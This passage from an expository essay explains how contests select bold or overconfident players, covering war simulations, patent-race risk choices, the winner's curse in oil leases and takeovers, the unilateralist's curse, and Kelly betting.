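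This argument is reasonable as an account of how human psychology evolved, but weaker as an account of who wins a particular contest. It depends on the calculation being too hard, and a firm or government with a planning staff can do it. The overconfident Greta also keeps her bias when the stakes change. If a fight costs 80 instead of 40, the accurate Greta works out that claiming against an apparent 55 loses 10 on average, so she stops. The overconfident Greta goes on claiming, and gains 37.5 on average compared with 39.2 for the accurate one. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues warn that biases which evolved to suit past conditions can do damage in modern ones.

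So Johnson and Fowler's result holds for behaviour. When the prize is large compared with the cost of a fight, people who claim boldly do better than people who claim only when they appear to be stronger. The model does not show that such contests select against judgment, because someone who acts on accurate beliefs does at least as well as someone with false ones. She doesn't need a taste for risk either, since her bold claims gain more than they lose on average. People do worse if they follow too timid a rule or are very risk-averse. Some people would refuse to claim against a rival who appears to be a 55, for example, because they would lose 40 half the time.

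Overconfidence also doesn't always lead to bold claims. Dawson and de Meza, in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, point out that people tend to be loss-averse as well as overconfident, and that loss aversion holds them back. If Greta believed her strength was 60 but refused to claim unless her rival looked at least 10 points weaker than that, she would behave just like someone who judged her own strength accurately and followed the simple rule. Her false belief would give her no advantage in a contest like this one.

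Van Veelen and Nowak mention that overconfidence could also win without improving decisions. People who overrate their skill at roulette lose money on average, but the biggest winners will be among those who played often. Overconfidence could therefore spread under very strong selection, such as winner-take-all, even if it lowers the average payoff. This is the same effect as in Dekel and Scotchmer's result about large fields, except that people gamble because of a mistaken belief rather than an inherited tendency.

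### A simulation of war

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, simulated a contest closer to the roulette example. Fifty states started on a grid of 30 by 30 provinces and conquered territory from one another. In most runs, the fighting continued until only one state was left.

Each state has a confidence factor, α, and believes its resources are α times their true amount. At the start, about half the states overrate their resources and half underrate them, and a few are extremely overconfident. Every state sees its neighbours' true resources, so a state's overconfidence doesn't deter its neighbours.

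In each period, a state collects one unit of resources from each of its provinces. It then estimates its chance of defeating each neighbour and attacks the one it thinks it is most likely to beat, if it puts that chance above 50 percent. A state with an α of 4 will therefore attack a neighbour almost four times as strong, and one with an α of 0.5 will attack only neighbours less than half as strong. A state fighting several neighbours divides its resources among them in proportion to their size. The outcome of each war depends on true resources and luck, and the winner takes one province from the loser. Provinces that are cut off from their capital, or whose capital falls, become new states with the same α.

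Overconfident states took over, even though all the extra wars they started were against stronger opponents. In one run, the surviving states overestimated their resources by a factor of about 4. States with an extremely high or extremely low α did badly.

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman explain the result partly by what they call the lottery effect. Overconfident states fight more wars, and many of them are destroyed, but a few win several in a row by luck. Each conquest adds to a state's resources, which makes the next one easier. A cautious state mostly fights when a stronger neighbour attacks it, and loses its territory bit by bit.

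Overconfident states are also more likely to attack the same victim at the same time. Suppose two states with 50 units each border a state with 60. If both judge their own strength accurately, neither attacks. If both have an α of 1.3, each believes it has 65 units, and both attack without coordinating. The victim has to split its resources, so each attacker fights with 50 units against 30. A lone attacker would have faced all 60 units and probably lost. The simulation leaves out defensive alliances, which the researchers acknowledge could protect weak states and reduce the advantage of overconfidence. They argue that such alliances are harder to form because each member would like the others to do the fighting.

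### When overconfident states stop winning

To test how much the result depended on their assumptions, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman varied the size and edges of the grid, the initial range of confidence, the number of states (10, 50 or 100) and how strongly a war's outcome depended on resources instead of luck. In all 162 combinations, the typical surviving state was overconfident. The median α averaged 1.6 and ranged from 1.05, which is only slightly overconfident, to 3.09. Overconfident states prevailed even when there were only ten states, whereas in Dekel and Scotchmer's model small fields often favour the safe option.

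The attack threshold matters more. If states attack only when they see a much better than even chance of winning, accurate states pass up wars they would probably win, and the advantage of overconfidence grows. With a threshold of 75 percent, for example, an accurate state refuses a war it has a 70 percent chance of winning. With a threshold below 50 percent, accurate states attack neighbours that are likely to beat them, and underconfident states do best. As in Greta's game, the false belief that helps is the one that offsets the flaw in the decision rule.

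The only loss from a war in these runs is also the province that the loser gives up. When the researchers made each side lose resources in proportion to its opponent's forces, the typical α among the survivors fell as these losses grew, and overconfidence prevailed only while they were fairly small. The researchers do not claim that overconfidence still benefits modern states, which face heavier losses in war.

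Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman distinguish overconfidence from risk-taking, which they define as attacking despite knowing that one will probably lose. They suggest that overconfidence is the better way to produce boldness, because it takes the odds into account and needs less information. But they did not simulate risk-taking states, and the two are hard to tell apart in their model. A state that knew its true strength but was willing to attack any neighbour less than four times as strong would fight the same wars as an overconfident state with an α of 4. It would need no more information, because every state in the model already sees its neighbours' true resources.

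The simulation therefore shows that boldness wins, but not whether the boldness comes from a false belief or from risk appetite. Greta gains on average from her bold claims, but a state in the simulation that attacks a stronger neighbour on its own loses territory on average. Such attacks make sense only for a ruler who cares far more about being the last one standing than about surviving with what he has, or for one who has misjudged his strength.

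## What kind of researcher or firm wins a patent race?

In a patent race, firms compete to make a discovery first, and the patent gives the winner the exclusive right to profit from it. The simplest models predict only that the firm that spends more is more likely to win. When firms can also choose how risky their research is, a firm's position in the race often matters more than its taste for risk, because usually only firms that are behind have a reason to gamble.

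### Discovery at random

The standard model comes from Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and Lee and Wilde (1980). A firm's spending determines its rate of discovery. A firm with a rate of 0.3 a year has a 0.3/365 chance of success on any one day, however long it has been searching. The first firm to succeed gets the patent. This is the lottery contest again, with rates in place of spending, so a firm's chance of winning is its rate divided by the sum of all firms' rates. If two firms have rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the discovery takes 2.5 years on average.

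In Loury's model, firms pay for their research at the start, while in Lee and Wilde's they pay for as long as the race lasts. As a result, with more rivals, each firm spends less in Loury's model and more in Lee and Wilde's, where a race that ends sooner also costs less.

We can learn little about risk appetite from this model, because its firms are identical and risk-neutral. If the firms differed in risk aversion, paid at the start, and got a discovery rate proportional to their spending, the earlier results about Dora and Emil would apply, and the less risk-averse firm would often spend more. But no firm could choose a riskier project with the same average time to discovery, because the discovery rate determines both the average and the spread. Doubling the rate halves both. No firm is ever ahead, either, because a firm that has searched for ten years without success has the same chance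 of discovery tomorrow as an equally funded firm that started today.

### Choosing a riskier project

Suppose instead that ten laboratories are looking for the same drug. Nine have projects that are equally likely to finish at any time between four and six years from now. The tenth can choose a project of the same kind or one that is equally likely to finish at any time between two and eight years from now. Both take five years on average, but the first gives it a 10 percent chance of winning and the second a 37 percent chance. A third of the time, the wider project finishes before year four, when no rival can have finished. Another third of the time it finishes after year six, but that is no worse for the laboratory than narrowly losing, since coming last pays the same as coming second. Its chance of winning would still be 37 percent if those late finishes came in year twenty.

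Against a single rival, each project wins half the time. Dekel and Scotchmer's tail dominance explains why the wider project gains an advantage as the number of rivals grows.

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, asked whether such races produce more risk than society would want. In their model, two firms produce results of varying quality, society uses only the better one, and the firm that produced it receives its full value. They compare a project whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 5 with one that ranges from 3 to 6. If firm B has the narrower project, firm A's choice has these effects:

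| Average value | A chooses 4 to 5 | A chooses 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A's reward | 2.33 | 2.61 |
| B's reward | 2.33 | 2.28 |
| Better result (value to society) | 4.67 | 4.89 |

Society gains from some risk here because it can ignore the worse result. But A gains 0.28 by choosing the wider project, while society gains only 0.22 because B loses 0.06. If the wider project cost 0.25 more than the narrower one, A would still choose it, and society would be worse off.

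Dasgupta and Maskin prove that firms take too much risk if good results don't become rare too quickly. Roughly, a result that is twice as good must be more than half as likely. Otherwise, firms can take too little risk. Suppose B's result is worth 1 nine times in ten and 4 otherwise, and A can have either a certain 2 or a gamble that gives 3 two times in three and 0 otherwise. A earns the value of its result only if it beats B's, so its reward averages 1.8 either way. A would therefore not spend anything extra on the gamble, even though the gamble raises the average value of the better result from 2.2 to 2.5.

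Winner-take-all patent races have no general bias toward too much or too little risk. Klette and de Meza (1986) contradicted an earlier analysis by Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), showing that if early and late discovery dates are distributed symmetrically, a race is never safer than society would want and may be riskier. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that the gap between competitors' choices and the socially best ones depends on how skewed the discovery dates are and how risk-averse the competitors are.

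A patent race, like other contests where everyone gambles, can produce too much risk without selecting risk-takers. In the table's example, the wider project wins as often as the narrower one and gives better results when it wins, so even a very risk-averse firm would choose it if both cost the same.

### Why rivals try the same thing

Firms also choose whether to follow the same approach as their rivals. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, which they split if both succeed. A popular approach has a 40 percent chance of working and an unusual one has a 20 percent chance. Firms that choose the same approach succeed or fail together. If both choose the popular approach, each gains 20 on average. A firm that switched to the unusual approach would gain only 16, so neither switches. But a switch would raise the chance that somebody makes the discovery from 40 to 52 percent, and the other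 firm's average gain from 20 to 36.

Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that researchers, both academics and those in firms, choose projects that are too similar. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, using different assumptions, find that similarity in itself matters to neither firms nor society. If Dasgupta and Maskin are right, a race can make researchers take too much risk while still choosing projects too much like their rivals'.

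### Leaders play safe and laggards gamble

In these models, firms start level and choose their projects once, but in a longer race one of them gets ahead. Suppose a firm leads by 10 points, and each firm's remaining progress follows a bell curve with the same average. The standard deviation is 5 points for a safe project and 20 for a risky one.

| Leader's project | Laggard's project | Laggard's chance of winning |
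|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 8% |
| Safe | Risky | 31% |
| Risky | Risky | 36% |

Risk helps the laggard and hurts the leader. The laggard would choose the risky project even if that project made 5 points less progress on average, because the laggard would still win 23 percent of the time. In *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, Cabral (2003) found conditions under which the same thing happens in a race with no final date, where firms can change their approach in every period.

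Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, explains why the same logic holds in a race without a finish line. A firm that has the whole market can't gain by moving further ahead, but it can lose a great deal if its rival catches up. A laggard with no market has little to lose by falling further behind. In this earlier model, both firms spend the same amount and each chooses one of two approaches. If they choose the same one, they succeed or fail together and the gap between them doesn't change. The leader therefore wants to copy the laggard's approach, while the laggard wants to choose a different one.

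Suppose the better of two approaches moves a firm forward one step 50 percent of the time, and the other 45 percent. If the leader takes the better approach and the laggard takes the other, the laggard catches up a step 22.5 percent of the time and falls another step behind 27.5 percent of the time. Being predictable would put either firm at a disadvantage, so both randomise, but the leader chooses the better approach more often than the laggard does. The gap grows on average because the laggard accepts slower expected progress for a chance to overtake the leader. If one approach is much better than the other, both firms choose it.

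In a two-boat yacht race, the leader similarly covers its rival, following the same course so that both get the same wind. Cabral notes that the best tactics are much less clear with more than two boats, and he suspects the same is true of research.

A leader may also gamble to protect a lead. In Rtischev's *Risk-Bearing in a Winner-Take-All Contest* (2008), players start with unequal wealth, may bet some of it, and compete for a prize that goes to whoever ends up richest. Suppose one player has 5 and the other has 3, and each can make a bet with a one-in-four chance of winning twice the stake and a three-in-four chance of losing it. On average, the bet loses a quarter of the stake. If the poorer player bets slightly more than 1 and the richer player doesn't bet, the poorer one wins the prize 25 percent of the time. If the richer player also makes a tiny bet, he stays ahead when both bets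 win, and the poorer player's chance falls to 19 percent. Both players therefore take a bet with bad odds, though the poorer one bets far more.

### Long shots when a firm can quit

Real firms can also abandon a race. Anderson and Cabral (2007) model a race in which firms cannot quit and can change how variable their progress is, but not its average. In this model, patient firms play safe when they are far enough ahead and gamble when they are far enough behind. Both may gamble when they are close together, and then one soon pulls away. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, lets firms leave and lets the risky option change their average progress as well.

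In Liu's model, two firms each pay a constant cost for as long as they stay in the race. Each firm chooses between a safe option, which moves it forward at a steady pace, and a risky one, which moves it forward or back at random. Only the firm in front can make the discovery, which happens at a constant rate, and that firm gets the whole prize.

Liu finds that the firm that is behind always chooses the risky option until it quits, however bad that option is. If it stayed in and played safe, the leader could play safe too. The gap would then never change, and the follower would be paying for a race it could not win.

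The leader's choice depends on how good the risky option is. Suppose the prize is worth 100, staying in the race costs 5 a year, the leader's rate of discovery is 0.2 a year, and both firms discount the future at 5 percent a year. The safe option yields one step of progress a year, and the risky option's progress over a year has a standard deviation of one step. Solving Liu's equations with these values gives the following results.

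| Average steps a year from the risky option | Follower gambles, then quits when behind by | Leader gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 steps | Never |
| 1 | 2.0 steps | Never |
| 1.1 | 2.5 steps | When ahead by more than 1.6 steps |
| 1.25 | 2.9 steps | Always |

In the first row, the risky option makes no progress on average, and the follower chooses it anyway. In the last row, the risky option is so much better than the safe one that the leader chooses it too. In the third row, surprisingly, the leader gambles only when far ahead. By then a lucky result would make the follower quit, and an unlucky one would still leave the leader in front.

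A firm that is behind may have other reasons to take an unusual path. Andrews's *Two Ways to the Top* (2016) models two firms that can use a standard technology or a "crazy" one with a lower chance of success. The standard technology costs the follower more the further behind it is, while the cost of the crazy one does not depend on the gap. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy technology, partly because the standard one has become too expensive.

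### What a bold winner reveals

In Liu's model, a follower that gambles and overtakes its rival has exactly the same preferences as the firm it beat. When the risky option averages one step a year, a follower that is one step behind eventually wins about 21 percent of the time, always by gambling. Someone who studied only these winners might wrongly conclude that patent races reward a taste for risk.

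Someone who studied every firm might make the opposite mistake and conclude that gambling lowers a firm's chances. The follower gambles from the start and loses 79 percent of the time, so firms that begin with the risky option win less often than firms that begin with the safe one. But the follower would have had no chance if it had played safe. Comparing gamblers with cautious firms is therefore informative only if the firms were in similar positions.

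A firm's choices when it is ahead are better evidence of its taste for risk. In the same example, a follower starts to play safe as soon as it takes the lead, and its rival starts to gamble. A firm that kept gambling after taking the lead would have to like risk, or have misjudged its position or the odds. This test fails when the risky option is better on average, because an ordinary firm might then choose it even when ahead.

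Risk appetite could still affect who wins by influencing when firms quit. Staying in means paying a sure cost for an uncertain prize, so a cautious laggard would probably give up earlier than a bold one. The laggards who went on to win would then be bolder than average. The firms in Liu's model are all risk-neutral, so it does not show how large this effect is.

### Evidence from laboratories and from history

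Experiments on patent races are more informative about effort than about risk. In one laboratory race, players who started level made the most effort, those who started ahead made less, and those who started behind made the least and were less likely to win. This partly agrees with the two-firm model in *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987), in which the leader invests more than the follower. The model also predicts that the follower is more likely to choose a riskier path than a safer one that takes the same effort on average, but differences in effort don't test that prediction.

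The history of science suggests that many winners were only slightly ahead of their rivals. The sociologist Robert Merton documented many cases of people independently making the same discovery, which he called "multiples". Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor which estimates that by the end of 1947 about 25 organisations could have made one, had they only known it was possible. They also quote the biologist Peter Medawar, who thought that if Watson and Crick had not found the structure of DNA, Linus Pauling almost certainly would have, and very soon. In races this close, a small difference in luck or timing could have changed the winner, so the winner's character explains little about why the discovery happened.

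Historical records leave out most of the losers. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that historians of science rarely report failed attempts, because the data are limited. Textbooks describe laboratories that succeeded with an unusual approach, but there is usually no record of those that tried one and failed. The recorded cases would therefore make bold research look more successful than it was, even if bold and cautious researchers had won equally often.

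## Is the winner the contestant with the most mistaken estimate?

Firms in a patent race can disagree about how to make a discovery and about what it is worth. When several rivals estimate the value of the same prize, the one with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is usually too high, a problem known as the winner's curse. Bidders who understand it can avoid losing money, but the most optimistic of them still tends to win.

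### Why the highest estimate is too high

Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, engineers at the oil company Arco, described the problem in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco wanted to avoid repeating a sale in which it had won every lease it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years.

In these sales, companies submit sealed bids for the right to drill on a tract of land or seabed. The highest bidder pays its bid, and the others lose only what they spent on surveys. The oil is worth about the same to every company, but nobody knows how much there is. Suppose the companies' estimates are right on average and their errors follow a bell curve. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two bidders, 1.16 with five, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. *On Competitive Bidding* supports the engineers'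 argument with a model and shows that it holds much more generally.

A company can allow for this by bidding less than its estimate. The table shows what happens if a tract is worth 100, the standard deviation of the errors is 20, and all bidders are risk-neutral, equally accurate and have only their own estimates to go on.

| Bidders | Highest estimate, on average | Amount each bidder subtracts in equilibrium | Winner's average gain |
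|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 35 | 24 |
| 5 | 123 | 31 | 8 |
| 10 | 131 | 35 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 150 | 52 | 1.5 |

A company with only one rival subtracts a lot from its estimate because it can bid low and still have a good chance of winning. It subtracts even more when there are a hundred bidders, because an estimate that beats 99 others is probably far too high.

Since every company subtracts the same amount, the company with the highest estimate still wins. It doesn't lose money, and it doesn't have to hold a false belief. With ten bidders, the winner's estimate is 131 on average, but a winner who understands the curse knows that the tract is probably worth much less. The auction selects a large error on one tract rather than an overconfident company, and the winner is no more likely than anyone else to have the highest estimate of the next tract.

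This changes if some companies correct too little. Suppose nine of ten bidders subtract 35 and the tenth subtracts only 15. The tenth wins about 34 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, and loses about 4 on each tract it wins. A company that makes larger errors than the others would also win too often if it subtracted the same amount, just as the manager with the riskiest projects comes first too often in a large field.

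Thaler (1988) points out in *The Winner's Curse* that a company that understands the curse can lower its bids, but if its rivals don't understand it, the company will then win very few auctions. He suggests that it might do better to explain the problem to its rivals so that they lower their bids too, which is what Capen and his colleagues did by publishing. A more cynical view is that complaining about the curse helps companies coordinate on low bids.

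### What people do in the laboratory

Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran the first experiment on the winner's curse in 1983. They auctioned jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8, to MBA students at Boston University in 48 auctions with between 4 and 26 bidders. The students underestimated the jars' value, with an average estimate of $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of about $2. However, this result depended heavily on a few extremely high bids, and the students got no feedback between auctions.

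In *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1986) gave bidders more opportunity to learn. They drew the value of the prize at random and gave each bidder a private signal of it that could be too high or too low by up to a known amount. If that amount is $12, the highest of four signals is $7.20 too high on average, and the highest of seven is $9 too high. After each auction, bidders saw everyone's bids and signals and the true value.

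In a later study with this design, newcomers lost an average of $2.57 per auction in their first nine auctions, when equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90, and 41 percent of them went bankrupt. Kagel and Levin's own bidders, who had taken part in at least one earlier experiment, did better, but only in small groups:

| Bidders | Average profit | Equilibrium profit | Auctions won by the highest signal |
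|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 | 75% |
| 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 | 63% |

These bidders raised their bids when they had more rivals, although they should have lowered them. The last column shows how often the bidder with the highest signal won, which would be 100 percent if everyone bid as the theory predicts. In the other auctions, somebody with a lower signal won by subtracting less than the bidder with the highest signal did, so some winners had corrected too little rather than started with the most inflated estimate.

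The evidence points to a mistake in judgment rather than an appetite for risk. Hansen and Lott argued that overbidding might be a rational gamble, since bidders could lose no more than their starting balance. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel 2003), a survey of these experiments, rejects this explanation because almost every bidder had a large enough balance that overbidding did not pay, and because limited losses should have caused more overbidding in small groups than in large ones. The survey also cites an experiment by Holt and Sherman that rules out the thrill of winning as the cause.

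In a game that Samuelson and Bazerman published in 1985, a buyer with no rivals makes an offer for a company, and the mistake is to ignore what the owners' acceptance reveals about its value. The company is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 a share to its owners, who know the value, and is worth 50 percent more to the buyer, who does not. The owners accept any offer that is at least as high as the value to them. Most people offer between $50 and $75. But the owners accept an offer of $60 only if the company is worth $60 or less to them, which is $30 on average. The company is then worth an average of $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 on average. Every offer above zero loses money on average. Charness and Levin (2009) turned the game into a choice for one person, with no seller to outguess, and people still overbid.

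### What experience changes

Kagel reports that bidders who have taken part in several auction experiments rarely bid more than the prize's expected value given that they hold the highest signal. They make profits, but well below the equilibrium level. Some of this improvement with experience may come from the worst bidders dropping out, since anyone who went bankrupt had to stop bidding.

Experience also makes the most optimistic bidder, the one with the highest signal, more likely to outbid the others. In another of Kagel and Levin's experiments, one bidder in each auction, the insider, knew the item's exact value. Among the outsiders, the bidder with the highest signal bid the most in 71 percent of auctions when the outsiders were inexperienced and 90 percent when they were very experienced, even though by then they had largely learned to avoid losses.

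What people learn does not transfer easily. Dyer, Kagel and Levin tested managers from construction firms who bid for contracts in their work, and found that they did no better than students. The researchers believe the managers had learned rules of thumb for their own industry rather than the underlying reasoning. Even after 20 rounds of the company-buying game with feedback, only five of 69 MBA students had learned to offer a dollar or less. Learning is also harder with more bidders. In an experiment described by EconPort, the curse was not a serious problem with three to eight experienced bidders but still mattered with twelve.

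Kagel notes that feedback outside the laboratory is usually slower and less complete. In a contest that happens only once, contestants get no feedback until it is over.

### Offshore oil leases

Capen and his colleagues wrote that, excluding the years before 1950, oil companies had earned less in the Gulf of Mexico than they would have from a local credit union. They also showed how much the companies' bids differed. In a 1969 Alaska sale, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. On 77 percent of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up.

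Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen later calculated the returns on 1,223 leases in the Gulf from 1954 to 1969. About 62 percent were dry, another 16 percent were unprofitable, and companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease at a discount rate of 12.5 percent. These losses are consistent with the winner's curse, but the companies could also have been so optimistic about the whole region that even the average bidder overestimated the oil.

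Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, found that the leases were profitable overall, given their assumptions about prices and a real discount rate of 5 percent. In areas without earlier leases, however, companies lost money on average when there were seven or more bidders. They may not have allowed enough for the winner's curse or known how many rivals they had. A company that expects three rivals and meets eight will subtract too little from its estimate even if it understands the curse.

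Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau also calculated how much each of 18 companies would have earned if it had scaled all its bids up or down while its rivals' bids stayed the same. Twelve would have earned more by bidding less. The median company's most profitable bids were 68 percent of its actual ones, and Texaco's were 15 percent. The calculation uses hindsight, and part of the difference between companies was luck. The researchers conclude that most companies knew their estimates were too high on the tracts they won, though some may not have realised by how much.

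Even a company that knows about the winner's curse can fail to correct for it. A geologist at a major oil company told Kagel that when the bidding department cut its bids and began to lose most auctions, the geologists raised their estimates, because they loved to drill and couldn't drill on tracts the company hadn't won.

### Hubris in takeovers

Companies usually pay well above the market price to buy another company, and the target's shareholders profit while the buyer's shareholders gain little or nothing. In *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, Roll (1986) explained this with a version of the winner's curse. In his account, the market price is already the best available estimate of the target's value, and the buyer's managers wrongly believe they know better.

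The winner's curse can then occur even when there is only one bidder. Suppose a target is worth its market price of 100, and potential buyers' estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Half of the potential buyers think the company is worth less than 100 and never make an offer. The other half overestimate its value by 16 on average. The public sees only their offers, so bidders look overconfident even though potential buyers as a group are not.

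If Roll is right, the target's value should rise when a takeover is announced, the buyer's should fall, and their combined value should fall slightly because of the costs of the deal. He found the evidence consistent with this, but warned that such studies are hard to interpret. *Overpaying in Corporate Takeovers* examined 96 acquisitions between 1974 and 1983. On average, the winning bidder paid a premium over the market price that was larger than the gain the market expected from the takeover, and buyers had significantly negative excess returns from 20 days before the announcement to 100 days after it. *The Hubris Hypothesis* (2017) also found strong evidence of overbidding in two more direct tests.

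Overpayment does not prove hubris, since managers who simply want to run a larger company would also overpay. But it does suggest that the wrong buyer can win a takeover contest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Investment Banks' Disagreement over Valuation Contributes to the Winner's Curse* (2021) explains that the target may go to the bidder who overpays the most rather than the one who could create the most value with it.

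Thaler suggests that previous success contributes to hubris. He cites a finding that the shares of successful bidders had beaten the market by 14.3 percent over more than a year before the merger. If part of that was luck, their managers may have mistaken it for skill.

### The unilateralist's curse

A similar problem can arise without a prize, when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that if each of them acts on her own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best, even though they all care only about the common good. The entry on the curse on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives the examples of leaking information about weapons, a single country using geoengineering against climate change, and introducing rabbits to Australia.

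Suppose an action would be harmful, and each of ten people has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With fifty people it is 92 percent. Nobody needs to be unusually reckless, because the most mistaken person's judgment determines whether the action is taken. If all ten relied on the same report and so made the same error, the chance would stay at 5 percent.

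Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that discourages people from acting alone. If the ten people took the step only when at least six favoured it, they would take a harmful one about three times in a million. Requiring all ten to agree would go too far, because if each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good step, at least one would block it 40 percent of the time.

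*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without general consent have often done good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their principle. The 40 percent figure applies only when the step is harmful, so it does not settle this disagreement. If most steps that people consider taking alone are good, discouraging them could do more harm than it prevents.

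Someone who wants to act alone can also correct her judgment as a careful bidder does. She should lower her estimate if nine equally well-informed people could have taken the step and decided against it, but she learns little from their inaction if they haven't considered it yet. The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to found a company or whether a new AI system is safe to release.

### When the highest estimate is a good sign

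The winner's curse depends on the prize being worth about the same to everybody. Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003), in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*, found that bids for offshore leases are consistent with this. But if a collector wants a painting only for her own pleasure and knows what it is worth to her, she makes no mistake by outbidding others.

Most prizes fall somewhere in between. Suppose the value of a prize to ten bidders varies with a standard deviation of 30, and their errors in judging it have a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate is then 49 above the average value. About 44 of this is real, because the bidder has more use for the prize than the others do, and only 5 is error. If the two standard deviations were swapped, 44 would be error. *Efficiency in Auctions with Private and Common Values* found that, in experiments where the prize had both kinds of value,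 some bidders fell for the winner's curse, but the prize went to the bidder with the most use for it nearly as often as theory predicts for rational bidders.

An optimistic bidder may also know something that the others don't. Some offshore tracts lay next to tracts where a company had already found oil, and the owners of the neighbouring leases knew more about them than other companies did. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that these owners won about half of such tracts and earned very high returns, no matter how many uninformed companies bid against them. Uninformed companies broke even on average on the tracts they won. Those tracts were worth much less when no neighbouring owner had bid.

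Kagel and Levin's insiders had the same advantage. In auctions with seven very experienced bidders and signals that could be wrong by up to $18, winning insiders gained $3.24 on average, and other winners gained $0.52. Inexperienced bidders who beat an insider lost money on average, because the insider had usually let them win at a price she knew was too high.

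## Which contests weed out gamblers?

Contests weed out gamblers mainly through repetition. A company can win an oil lease by overpaying, but it runs out of money if it overpays every time. An organiser can also discourage gambling by changing the prizes, but this sometimes reduces effort and doesn't always keep gamblers out of first place.

### Staking everything ten times

Suppose a contestant can bet any share of her money on a coin that lands in her favour 60 percent of the time. She gains the amount she staked if she wins and loses it if she doesn't. If she cares only about her average wealth, she should stake everything each time, because each bet then multiplies her money by 1.2 on average. But she has money left after ten rounds only if she wins all ten, which happens 0.6 percent of the time.

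In 1956, John Kelly of Bell Labs proposed maximising the average logarithm of wealth instead. For an even-money bet, this means staking the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which is 20 percent here. Gamblers call this share the Kelly fraction. The typical result of ten rounds is six wins and four losses, which leaves her with 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ = 1.22 times her starting money. If she staked 40 percent, the same results would leave her with 2 percent less than she started with.

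Thorp (1975) describes two advantages of Kelly's rule. Someone who follows it eventually becomes richer than anyone with the same opportunities and an essentially different strategy, and the ratio of their fortunes keeps growing. She also reaches a distant target soonest on average. These advantages take time to appear. If two contestants bet on the same coin, one staking 40 percent of her money each round and the other 20 percent, the first is ahead 38 percent of the time after ten rounds, 13 percent after 100, and less than 0.1 percent after 1,000.

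A large field favors gamblers. Suppose each contestant stakes everything, round after round, on a separate even-money bet with a 60 percent chance of winning. With ten such contestants, the chance that at least one survives ten rounds is about 6 percent. With a thousand, it is over 99 percent. A survivor holds 1,024 times the original stake, while a Kelly bettor who wins all ten rounds holds only 6.2 times hers. If the prize goes to the richest contestant, one of the thousand gamblers will almost certainly win it.

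| Rounds | Chance that one all-in bettor survives | All-in bettors needed for an even chance of a survivor | Typical Kelly bettor's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 9 | 1.1 times the start |
| 10 | 0.6% | 115 | 1.2 times |
| 20 | 0.004% | 19,000 | 1.5 times |
| 30 | 0.00002% | 3.1 million | 1.8 times |

Each extra round multiplies the number of gamblers needed by about 1.7, so a field ten times as large makes up for only four or five more rounds. Repeated rounds therefore weed out gamblers unless the field is enormous or there are only a few rounds.

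This assumes that bankruptcy is final and that the gamblers' luck is independent. A gambler who can find new backers after going broke is in effect a new contestant each time, so easy refinancing acts like a larger field. If all thousand gamblers bet on the same coin, they would all go broke 99.4 percent of the time.

### Ending up richer than one rival

The all-in bettor has the advantage in one round against one rival. If she and a Kelly bettor bet on the same coin, she beats him 60 percent of the time, ending with 2 to his 1.2. Her chance of beating him falls to 36 percent after two rounds and 0.6 percent after ten.

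In *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (2011, first published in 1980), Bell and Cover worked out the best strategy for a single round. Each player should first exchange her money for a random amount, equally likely to be anything from zero to twice what she had, and then invest it by Kelly's rule. Randomizing matters because a predictable rival is easy to beat. Against someone who always starts with 1, a player could take a fair bet that turns 1 into 1.01 with a 99 percent chance and into nothing otherwise, and be ahead 99 percent of the time.

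The randomised Kelly bettor can't be exploited in this way. The all-in bettor still wins the toss 60 percent of the time, but when she does, she has more money than the Kelly bettor only 83 percent of the time, so she wins half of the contests. A one-off contest between two people rewards extra randomness but doesn't require a worse investment. Cover writes in *Selected Papers on Portfolio Theory* that each player should choose a randomised version of the portfolio that is best for long-run growth.

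A contest for an overwhelming lead calls for much more gambling than a contest simply to finish ahead. *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (1988) considers contests in which a player wins only if she ends up several times as rich as her rival. If she must end up ten times as rich, her best strategy, leaving the investment aside, is a fair bet that ruins her nine times in ten and otherwise gives her a random amount between zero and 20 times her money. Against a rival who plays well, she then wins 5 percent of the time, and no other fair bet gives her a better chance.

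### Which investors survive in a market

Such contests recur in financial markets without anyone organising them. Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé study how price changes and dividends shift wealth between investors with different strategies.

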